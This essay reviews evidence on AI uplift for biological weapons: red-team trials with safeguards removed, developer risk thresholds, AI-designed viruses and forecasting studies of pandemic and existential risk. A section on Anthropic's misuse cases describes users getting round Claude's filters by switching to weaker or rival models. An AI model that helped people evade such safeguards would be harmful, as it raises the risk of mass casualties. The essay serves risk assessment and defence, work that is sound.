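| AI as an accelerator of discovery | As great as that of whatever it helps to find | Anyone with a capable model | Safeguards, need for experiments | Faster protective research | Beginning | Any |

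## How much does AI make such weapons easier to obtain?

The fullest evidence is on biological weapons, because AI companies and outside researchers have been running trials for several years. These trials measure "uplift", or how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with other resources, such as a search engine. An attacker who gets a large uplift on one part of the work may still be unable to finish the rest.

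### Four barriers

A biological attack requires information, hands-on laboratory skill, materials and intent. AI most obviously helps with information. Biologists have published thousands of papers written for specialists, and a chatbot can find the relevant ones and explain them. It may also make up for some missing skill if someone can describe a failed experiment and get good advice on what went wrong. It cannot provide materials, and suppliers can still refuse to sell them. It is also unlikely to make many people want to cause an epidemic, although someone who had dismissed the idea as hopeless might reconsider if it began to look feasible.

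Suppose, for illustration, that a determined person has a 10 per cent chance of getting the information right, a 5 per cent chance of mastering the laboratory work and a 20 per cent chance of obtaining the materials. If these chances are independent, the attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. An AI system that removed the information barrier would raise this to one in a hundred. Nearly all attempts would still fail, but if a hundred people tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from about 10 per cent to 63 per cent.

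### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

The sect Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, its own laboratories and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it tried several times between 1990 and 1995 to spread disease. In 1993 its members released bacteria from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but there is no record that anyone fell ill, and scientists who later examined samples found a harmless strain. The sect's chemical weapons were more effective, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands.

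Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the sect for their study *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They attributed much of the sect's failure with biological weapons to a lack of practical experience, and described how hierarchy and secrecy distorted the scientists' work.

An AI adviser could have corrected some of the sect's mistakes. Members who unknowingly cultivated a harmless strain lacked expert advice, which is what chatbots are best at giving. But a chatbot would not have given them practical laboratory skill or made their leader more willing to hear bad news. How reassuring the sect's failure still is depends on how much of it came from a lack of skill rather than a lack of advice. Recent trials help separate the two because some test people on paper and others in a laboratory.

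### Better plans and better answers

In January 2024, RAND published a trial in which teams planned a biological attack with or without a chatbot. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models used were much weaker than today's, and their safeguards hindered the teams.

In a trial reported in May 2025, however, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. Each average had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true ratio is very uncertain. A plan that scores well can still contain a mistake that would ruin it. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a serious risk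 and released the model with stricter protections than any earlier model had.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 57 people who were new to biology. Of these, 47 had a technical background and some programming experience, and 10 came from subjects such as English and philosophy. They worked at a computer on eight sets of biology problems, some of them relevant to weapons. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But they did worse than the AI models alone, so they seem to have wasted some of the help they got.

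The difference between 2.53 and 4.16 does not mean that AI became more useful between the two trials, because the first is a ratio of marks for a written plan and the second is a ratio of accuracy on set problems. Ratios also leave out the starting point. Rises from 5 to 20 per cent and from 20 to 80 per cent are both fourfold, but only the second would make someone reliable.

AI also helps trained biologists. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 when planning catastrophic scenarios with the model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 0.37 with the internet alone. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

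### In the laboratory

By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn that knowledge into working experiments. Earlier laboratory studies had been short or had involved ten people at most.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory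 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and four hours of practice with AI, but no instruction in biology.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain each difference. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned to do before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and a factor below 1 would mean that AI lowers the chance of success.

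With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had also underestimated the difficulty, predicting completion rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

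AI seemed to help in some ways. The participants with AI generally got further through each task before giving up or running out of time, and they mastered one basic technique about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong details on a harder task, and beginners may not know enough to spot such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody do delicate work teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, the participants with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

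In the trial, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would face those difficulties, but could also work for more than eight weeks, study at home and use newer models. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virologists within two months, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026 and does not cover people who already have laboratory experience.

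### How the developers rate their models

Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of these weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.1 the same rating.

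The CB-1 rating doesn't necessarily contradict the trial in Cambridge, where AI barely helped beginners. The models are a year newer than those in the trial, and the rating is partly a precaution. Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the threshold because it cannot be confident that it has not. Nobody has reported a beginner succeeding.

The evidence on CB-2 comes from people with more expertise. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the teams had experts on plant disease, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other three. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that AI can now substitute for much specialist knowledge, at least in planning.

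When experts tried to plan attacks with the model's help, the biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. They found that it was overconfident and seldom had new ideas. It sometimes presented guesses as figures or got quantities wrong by a factor of ten. People carried these errors into their plans unless they knew how to challenge the model.

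Anthropic kept the same rating for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the company's own assessment, quotes results from a similar exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for a slightly weaker model, but no plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2. He objects that Anthropic has not said what score would change the rating, so models could cross the threshold gradually without any single result prompting concern.

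OpenAI has two similar levels. "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat, and "Critical" means that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way, and it gave GPT-5 the same rating in August. That month, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level, which the company sets below its threshold for serious risk. The three companies use different tests and definitions, and each judges its own models.

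### Five cases from Anthropic

Trials cannot show whether anyone is trying to use AI in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which customers used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, this is the first disclosure of its kind by a private firm. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they meant any harm.

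In the most worrying case, scientists sought Claude's help with a grant application for research at a military institute on making a virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests and the company banned the accounts, but the people who had arranged the scientists' access returned within days. They began sending sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models, though Claude still gave some help with editing the research reports.

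Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's better models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used only its weakest ones. The company judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. Someone else used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on how certain viruses disable the body's defences, which took about an hour. The filter allowed it because the project was about weakening a virus.

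The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One scientist built a system for designing new toxins in the hope of finding painkillers and other medicines, though it might equally have produced poisons. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic's filter let most of this through. The company had built it to stop novices from making known weapons, and it cannot distinguish an expert seeking a drug from one seeking a poison based on a technical question.

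Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic did not think the cases showed an imminent threat, but it did think they showed that states of concern have significant dual-use research under way and routinely get round its access controls. In 30 days of activity linked to such states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

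The cases are better evidence of who wants help from AI than of how much it helps them. There was no comparison group, and a laboratory that can handle dangerous viruses could presumably have written its own grant application, though more slowly. The customers were also professionals with state backing, whereas most of the trials simulate lone amateurs. These professionals may not even know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic says that most of the scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

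### Viruses designed by AI

Chatbots learn mainly from text, but some other AI systems learn from genetic sequences and can write new ones. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used such a system to design a synthetic virus. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes this as the first time that generative AI had created an organism not seen in nature. Scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, had already described similar work in a preprint in September 2025. Of the roughly 300 AI-written designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses, which infect bacteria and are harmless to people.

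The research showed that AI can write a complete, working genome, which is a real advance on altering an existing virus one piece at a time. It did not show that AI can design a virus that would harm people, let alone cause a pandemic. The viruses had very small genomes, based on one that biologists have studied for decades, and about 19 designs in 20 failed. The developers had also kept viruses that infect people out of the training data. Skilled scientists still had to build and test every design in a laboratory.

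The same tools could become more dangerous as they improve. According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities warn that developers often release biological AI models without basic safety assessments. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates that AI-enabled weapons work.

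### How much protection is left

The case that present safeguards are adequate relies more on the difficulty of biology than on the filters. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina points out that AI speeds up reading and design, but somebody still has to grow, alter and handle dangerous organisms. She expects this to remain true for the foreseeable future. She also argues that viruses are typically either very lethal or very contagious, because one that kills its host quickly has less chance to spread, and that changing this is very hard. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew a similar conclusion about laboratory work from history. Even the American and Soviet programmes, with huge budgets and thousands of staff, had trouble moving know-how between teams, because so much of it lay in the habits of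 people who had worked together for years.

If that is right, the safeguards on chatbots only have to contain a modest additional risk, and there is some evidence that they do. They restricted one researcher to models too weak to be of much use. Much of the information a novice would want is already in libraries, and stricter filters would hinder people developing vaccines and treatments. Existing filters have already obstructed a considerable amount of legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 for this reason, but continued to bar dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology.

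Critics can accept that laboratory work is hard and still argue that AI could make such weapons easier for trained biologists to obtain. A trained biologist already has the skill that the novices in Cambridge lacked, and may be missing only knowledge from a neighbouring field, which is where experts say the models help them most. The published laboratory trials tested beginners, so they don't directly measure how much AI helps trained biologists, to whom it might matter most. There are far fewer trained biologists than members of the general public, and very few of them would want to cause an epidemic, but a single group would be enough to cause one.

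The trade-off between lethality and contagion is also only a tendency, since the Black Death was both very deadly and very contagious. A company's safeguards cover only its own models. Anthropic's first case shows that customers it turns away will look for a more permissive company, and people can download some capable models and run them without any company seeing what they ask. Checks on AI users therefore prevent misuse only to the extent that most developers adopt them.

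Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology in which 70 per cent of more than 100 national security specialists thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two or three years. These are opinions, and the specialists who predicted the results of the Cambridge trial overestimated how much AI would help beginners.

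Aum Shinrikyo's failure is less reassuring than it was in the 1990s. A similar group today could get much better advice without having to trust an outside expert with its secret. It would still have to do the laboratory work, and the best available trial suggests most beginners would fail. That barrier could weaken as machines take over more of the routine handling in laboratories. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimate does not cover AI systems connected to such equipment.

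## How is the baseline risk estimated, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

There is no record of engineered pandemics from which to calculate how often they happen, so researchers estimate the risk indirectly. Some infer what they can from how long humanity has survived. Others ask experts or practised forecasters for their judgement, or break an attack into steps and multiply the chances of each. Published estimates of the chance that disease will end humanity, or ruin its future, differ by a factor of more than 200. Part of the gap is real disagreement, and part arises because the estimates cover different events and periods.

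### What survival so far rules out

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters often wiped out species like ours. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this survival record to set an upper limit on the natural risk. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e<sup>−*μt*</sup>. At a rate of one in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance would still be only one in ten. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a limit of one in 870,000 a year, or roughly one in 8,700 a century. The method covers all natural dangers,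 including undiscovered ones.

However, a long record of survival may be misleading, because only a species that lasts long enough to develop science can ask how long it has lasted. It may therefore find that it has a long past even if its world is very dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this observer selection could distort their limits. In their simplest model, a species becomes an observer by chance, at a constant rate, and the limits never change by more than a factor of two. This is because the few species that became observers in a very dangerous world would have had to do so quickly. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and becoming an observer normally took a million, those few species would have about 1,000 years of history, whereas humans have at least 200,000. The argument fails if science takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, with no chance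 of developing early, but they find that implausible.

None of this covers dangers that people have created, for which the record is very short. Applied to the 81 years since 1945, the same method and one-in-ten standard rule out only extinction rates above about 2.8 per cent a year. At that rate humanity would have a 6 per cent chance of lasting a century, so ruling it out is little comfort. AI-assisted biology has a record of only a few years, which rules out almost nothing. Also, as Nielsen argued, few of the things that people can now design on purpose have arisen by chance.

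Philosophers disagree about whether even those 81 years count as evidence. On one view, survivors learn nothing about the risk from having survived, because if a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be here to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow" in 2010. On the other view, someone in 1945 could have predicted that a very high risk would probably kill everyone within decades. That didn't happen, which is evidence against a very high risk. The models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fit the second view, since they correct only for the time it took for observers to appear and count all later survival in full. The dispute matters much less for smaller disasters, such as an epidemic that kills a million people, because many people survive to record them.

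### Ord's one in six

The best-known estimates of human-made risk come from the philosopher Toby Ord. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He estimated the risk from AI beyond human control at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30, from nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each, and from natural pandemics at one in 10,000.

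In an interview published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that these numbers were his own judgements, accurate at best to an order of magnitude, and that he did not think the evidence in the book would compel a reader to accept them. He gave them because he thought it almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or something far higher. He calculated the figure for AI from about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

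Ord's estimate of one in six already includes his expectation that governments and scientists will recognize the dangers and act on them, so it is not a baseline risk. If they mostly go on ignoring the dangers, his estimate is about one in three. He preferred the lower figure as his headline partly because "business as usual" was hard to define. It could mean that protective efforts stay at their present level, or that they keep growing as they have been.

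In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed the four largest risks but gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones so heavily that none had changed enough to need revising. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. Covid-19, for example, had exposed weak institutions but had also shown that several vaccines could be ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years.

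He also distinguished two reasons an estimate can fall. Emissions were lower than the worst projections partly because people had acted, which reduced the danger and shows that prevention works. Scientists had also narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but a fall for this reason isn't evidence for prevention, because it means the danger had been smaller all along.

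### Experts against superforecasters

One person's judgement is a weak basis for policy, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gathered forecasts from many people. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to change each other's minds, and they could win money for being persuasive.

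The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, which is a little below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

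The two groups were much further apart on extinction from disease. Bridget Williams, who wrote up these results with the institute, reports that the biological risk experts' median estimate was 1.01 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.012 per cent. But only seven of the 14 biological risk experts completed the final survey, and eight of the 14 were graduate students. The organisers had also kept these questions out of the group discussions because they feared somebody would write down a dangerous idea, so nobody had to defend an answer. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for particular routes to disaster, such as a laboratory escape or a terrorist attack. Williams suggests that one group or both may not have connected their overall figure to the ways the disaster could happen.

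Four months of argument hardly changed anybody's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. This fits the forecasts of the participants most worried about AI, which were extreme for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants offered more practical explanations in the comments on the institute's announcement. They said that the work took far longer than they had expected and that a slow exchange of written comments was a poor way to settle disagreements.

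The sample was also unusual. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and experts willing to spend months debating existential risk are probably not typical of their fields.

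By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that domain experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to their views of the long-term risks, so the results don't settle whose risk estimates to trust. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a reason to discount any low estimate of risk that depended on slow progress in AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, however, so they didn't underestimate technological change in general.

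Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicts no change. Such a rule scores very well on rare events until one happens. For the same reason, a good score on questions about disasters that didn't occur cannot show whether a forecaster's estimate of 1 per cent should have been 0.01 per cent.

People are bad at telling such numbers apart. When the institute also surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds ("one in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff, replying to a reader who had pointed this out, thought the format would sway experts and superforecasters less, but the team had not tested this. An effect even a thousandth as large would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

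In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people from the two sides of the AI debate more time with each other and had them look for questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

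Forecasts may be more trustworthy when the event is smaller and nearer. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people was in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

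The participants also considered safeguards in a different scenario, where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The experts' median estimate was 1.25 per cent without the safeguards. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies kept their best models closed and hard to manipulate, and the law required synthetic DNA companies to check their customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. That is encouraging for targeted controls, but it is a guess about how well untried rules would work under conditions that don't exist yet.

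Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. According to the experts' earlier forecasts, the risk for 2028 should now be 1.5 per cent. But a newer survey, carried out after August 2025, again produced a median of 0.3 per cent. It had different participants, though its slightly broader definition should if anything have raised the figure. Perhaps people who imagined an AI passing the test also imagined other advances that had not happened, or they thought less of the test once an AI had passed it. Conditional forecasts like these may not reliably predict what similar people will think once the condition is met.

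The newer survey accompanied the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where AI barely helped beginners. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, the forecast fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

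A null result in the laboratory therefore lowered the estimate by about a third. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, the panel's median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent. The panel at least adjusts its forecasts in response to evidence, which the tournament's participants hardly did, and the second round brought its members' estimates closer together.

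In the first round, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times higher. The median doesn't show such differences. If nine experts say 0.01 per cent and one says 10 per cent, the median is 0.01 per cent and the average is about 1 per cent. There is no agreed rule for choosing between the median and the average. A single extreme estimate has little effect on the median, even when it comes from someone who may have noticed something the others missed.

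Over a century, a constant risk of 0.3 per cent a year compounds to 1 − 0.997<sup>100</sup>, or about 26 per cent. A risk of 0.2 per cent a year compounds to 18 per cent, and 1.5 per cent to 78 per cent. But the forecasters were asked only about 2028, and technology will change over a century.

Compounding also treats the yearly rate as known. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the true rate is 3 per cent a year and a 90 per cent chance that it is practically zero. The estimate for next year should still be 0.3 per cent, but the chance of an epidemic over a century is under 10 per cent, because the rate is probably too low to produce one. The more uncertain the rate is, the more compounding overstates the long-run risk.

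The 26 per cent estimate is for an epidemic of this kind, and the chance of one that ends civilisation is far lower. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is 12,000 times as high as a death toll of 100,000, and humanity has recovered from many far worse epidemics. Nobody knows what share of human-caused epidemics would kill a billion people. If it were one in a thousand, the chance of devastation by this route would be about 0.03 per cent a century.

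### Counting the people who could do it

Another approach starts with the potential attackers. Let *N* be the number of people able to cause an epidemic, *a* the chance that each of them tries in a given year, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks per year is *N* × *a* × *s*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people are capable of an attack, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. That gives an average of 0.001 successful attacks a year, or one every thousand years. If technology raises the number of capable people to a million, and each person is no more likely to try or to succeed, the average rises to 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.

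The hundredfold increase assumes that nothing else changes, but the newcomers would probably be less skilled than the original 10,000. If only one in a thousand of their attempts succeeded, the rate would rise to about 0.002, double the old figure. Estimating the risk therefore requires knowing how skilled these people would be, as well as how many can follow the instructions.

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published estimates for biological catastrophes in 2017, and in 2019 John Sotos used the same kind of reasoning about numbers of capable people to ask how long technological civilisations can last. A more recent model, in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), has better-documented inputs. Righetti considered only individuals and very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic. He drew on past cases, interviews, comparisons with other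 kinds of crime and accident, and a forecasting survey.

Righetti estimated that about 89,000 people could currently engineer a virus. The chance that any one of them would try in a given year ranged from about three in ten million, for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, down to one in 100 million, for people without a science degree. About one attack in five would cause an epidemic, which would typically kill 2.5 million people. These estimates gave a 0.15 per cent chance of such an epidemic each year. He then supposed that AI had enabled a further 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and had also become good at helping to plan attacks. The number of capable people rose to 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1 per cent. The Cambridge trial found that the models of mid-2025 provided nowhere near that much help.

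The average expected toll went from 2,000 deaths a year to 14,000. Seasonal influenza kills far more, several hundred thousand people a year, but the expected toll is an average over many years with no deaths and a very rare year with millions.

Righetti's 90 per cent range runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent a year for the present risk, and from 0.15 to 13 per cent a year for the AI scenario. Such wide ranges are to be expected when multiplying uncertain numbers. If each of three inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the product can still easily be wrong by a factor of about 50. Adding detail to the model does not help if the extra inputs are also guesses. The input for intent is especially hard to check, because people who want to start an epidemic rarely reveal their intentions. Righetti notes that specialists using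 similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and about laboratory accidents.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own inputs. Their medians were 0.1 per cent for the present and 0.6 per cent with stronger AI. These figures are close to Righetti's, and not far from the 0.3 and 1.5 per cent in the institute's survey. But the estimates were not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Righetti helped run the institute's survey, the institute helped with his, and the reviewers could see his estimates.

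### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the higher estimates have very little support. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) finds no argument in Ord's chapter on pandemics that leads to the estimate of one in 30. The chapter describes laboratory escapes, the Soviet weapons programme, the falling cost of biotechnology and the sect Aum Shinrikyo. Sceptics accept nearly all of this, but Thorstad objects that none of it shows that anyone could make a disease capable of destroying humanity's future, let alone that there is a 3 per cent chance of somebody doing so.

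Thorstad also complains about what Ord left out. He quotes a leading specialist who judged that the Soviet programme, though huge, never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle. Ord presents Aum Shinrikyo as a group that sought the destruction of humanity, but Thorstad says that research on the sect shows this is false. If he is right, Aum Shinrikyo can't serve as the best example of the apocalyptic residual.

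Most other estimates are lower than Ord's. Thorstad notes that many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's are lower by orders of magnitude, and he thinks even those have little support. Some of this work extrapolates from known attacks to unprecedented ones using a power law, a statistical pattern in which attacks become rarer in a regular way as they get larger. Even the published power-law estimate most favourable to Ord is orders of magnitude below his. Thorstad also argues that most imaginable events have far less than a one-in-10,000 chance of ending civilisation, so anyone who proposes that figure for natural pandemics should explain why they didn't choose one in ten billion. He doubts that 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would include a single existential catastrophe.

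Readers of the post had some good replies. Ten thousand repeats of Covid-19 is the wrong test, because the worry is about natural pandemics much deadlier than Covid-19. Ord's estimate also covers the whole century, and nobody in 2023 can have empirical evidence about what amateurs will be able to do with the biology of 2085. Thorstad appeals to a sceptical consensus among experts, but part of his evidence for it is a four-person panel and two papers with seven authors in total. The seven biological risk experts in the tournament gave extinction a 1 per cent chance, which is closer to Ord's view than to Thorstad's, though they were hardly a representative group either.

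Thorstad seems right that nobody could derive a risk of one in 30 from the evidence Ord presents, and Ord more or less says so himself. But this doesn't show that the true risk is tiny. Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the two sides disagree about which claim is extraordinary. Someone who expects biology to keep getting cheaper and more powerful for 75 years may find it more extraordinary to claim that nothing terrible will become possible. Thorstad's objections also apply mainly to existential catastrophe. They are much weaker against a forecast of 0.3 per cent a year for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, because such an epidemic needs no new kind of pathogen.

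A separate criticism is that, even if the risk is high, preventing it in any one century gains less than it seems to. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people overvalue prevention when they confuse the risk in one period with the risk over the whole future, or ignore the background of other risks. Suppose, for illustration, that every century carries a one-in-six chance of extinction. Humanity can then expect to survive another five centuries on average. Eliminating all of this century's risk would raise the average to six. The gain would be one century whatever the constant risk was, because those who survived this century would still face the same risk in the next.

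Ord would answer that the risk will not stay constant. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a period this dangerous can last only a few centuries, since humanity will either fail or bring the risks under control. If later centuries are safe, getting through this one matters a great deal. The case for very burdensome prevention therefore depends on both today's risk and a forecast about the distant future.

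### A very thin record

According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic on the scale that the forecasters were considering, so an estimate based on past frequency has to start from zero unless it gives some weight to failed attempts. Williams describes the tournament's participants arguing over whether to count failed attempts, and most chose to count only events that had actually happened.

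The absence of such an epidemic since 1945 is only limited evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly risk had been 0.3 per cent throughout, there would still have been a 78 per cent chance of seeing none by now. At 1.5 per cent a year, the chance would have been 29 per cent. The record is strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, but we can't use it to tell 0.3 per cent from 0.003 per cent.

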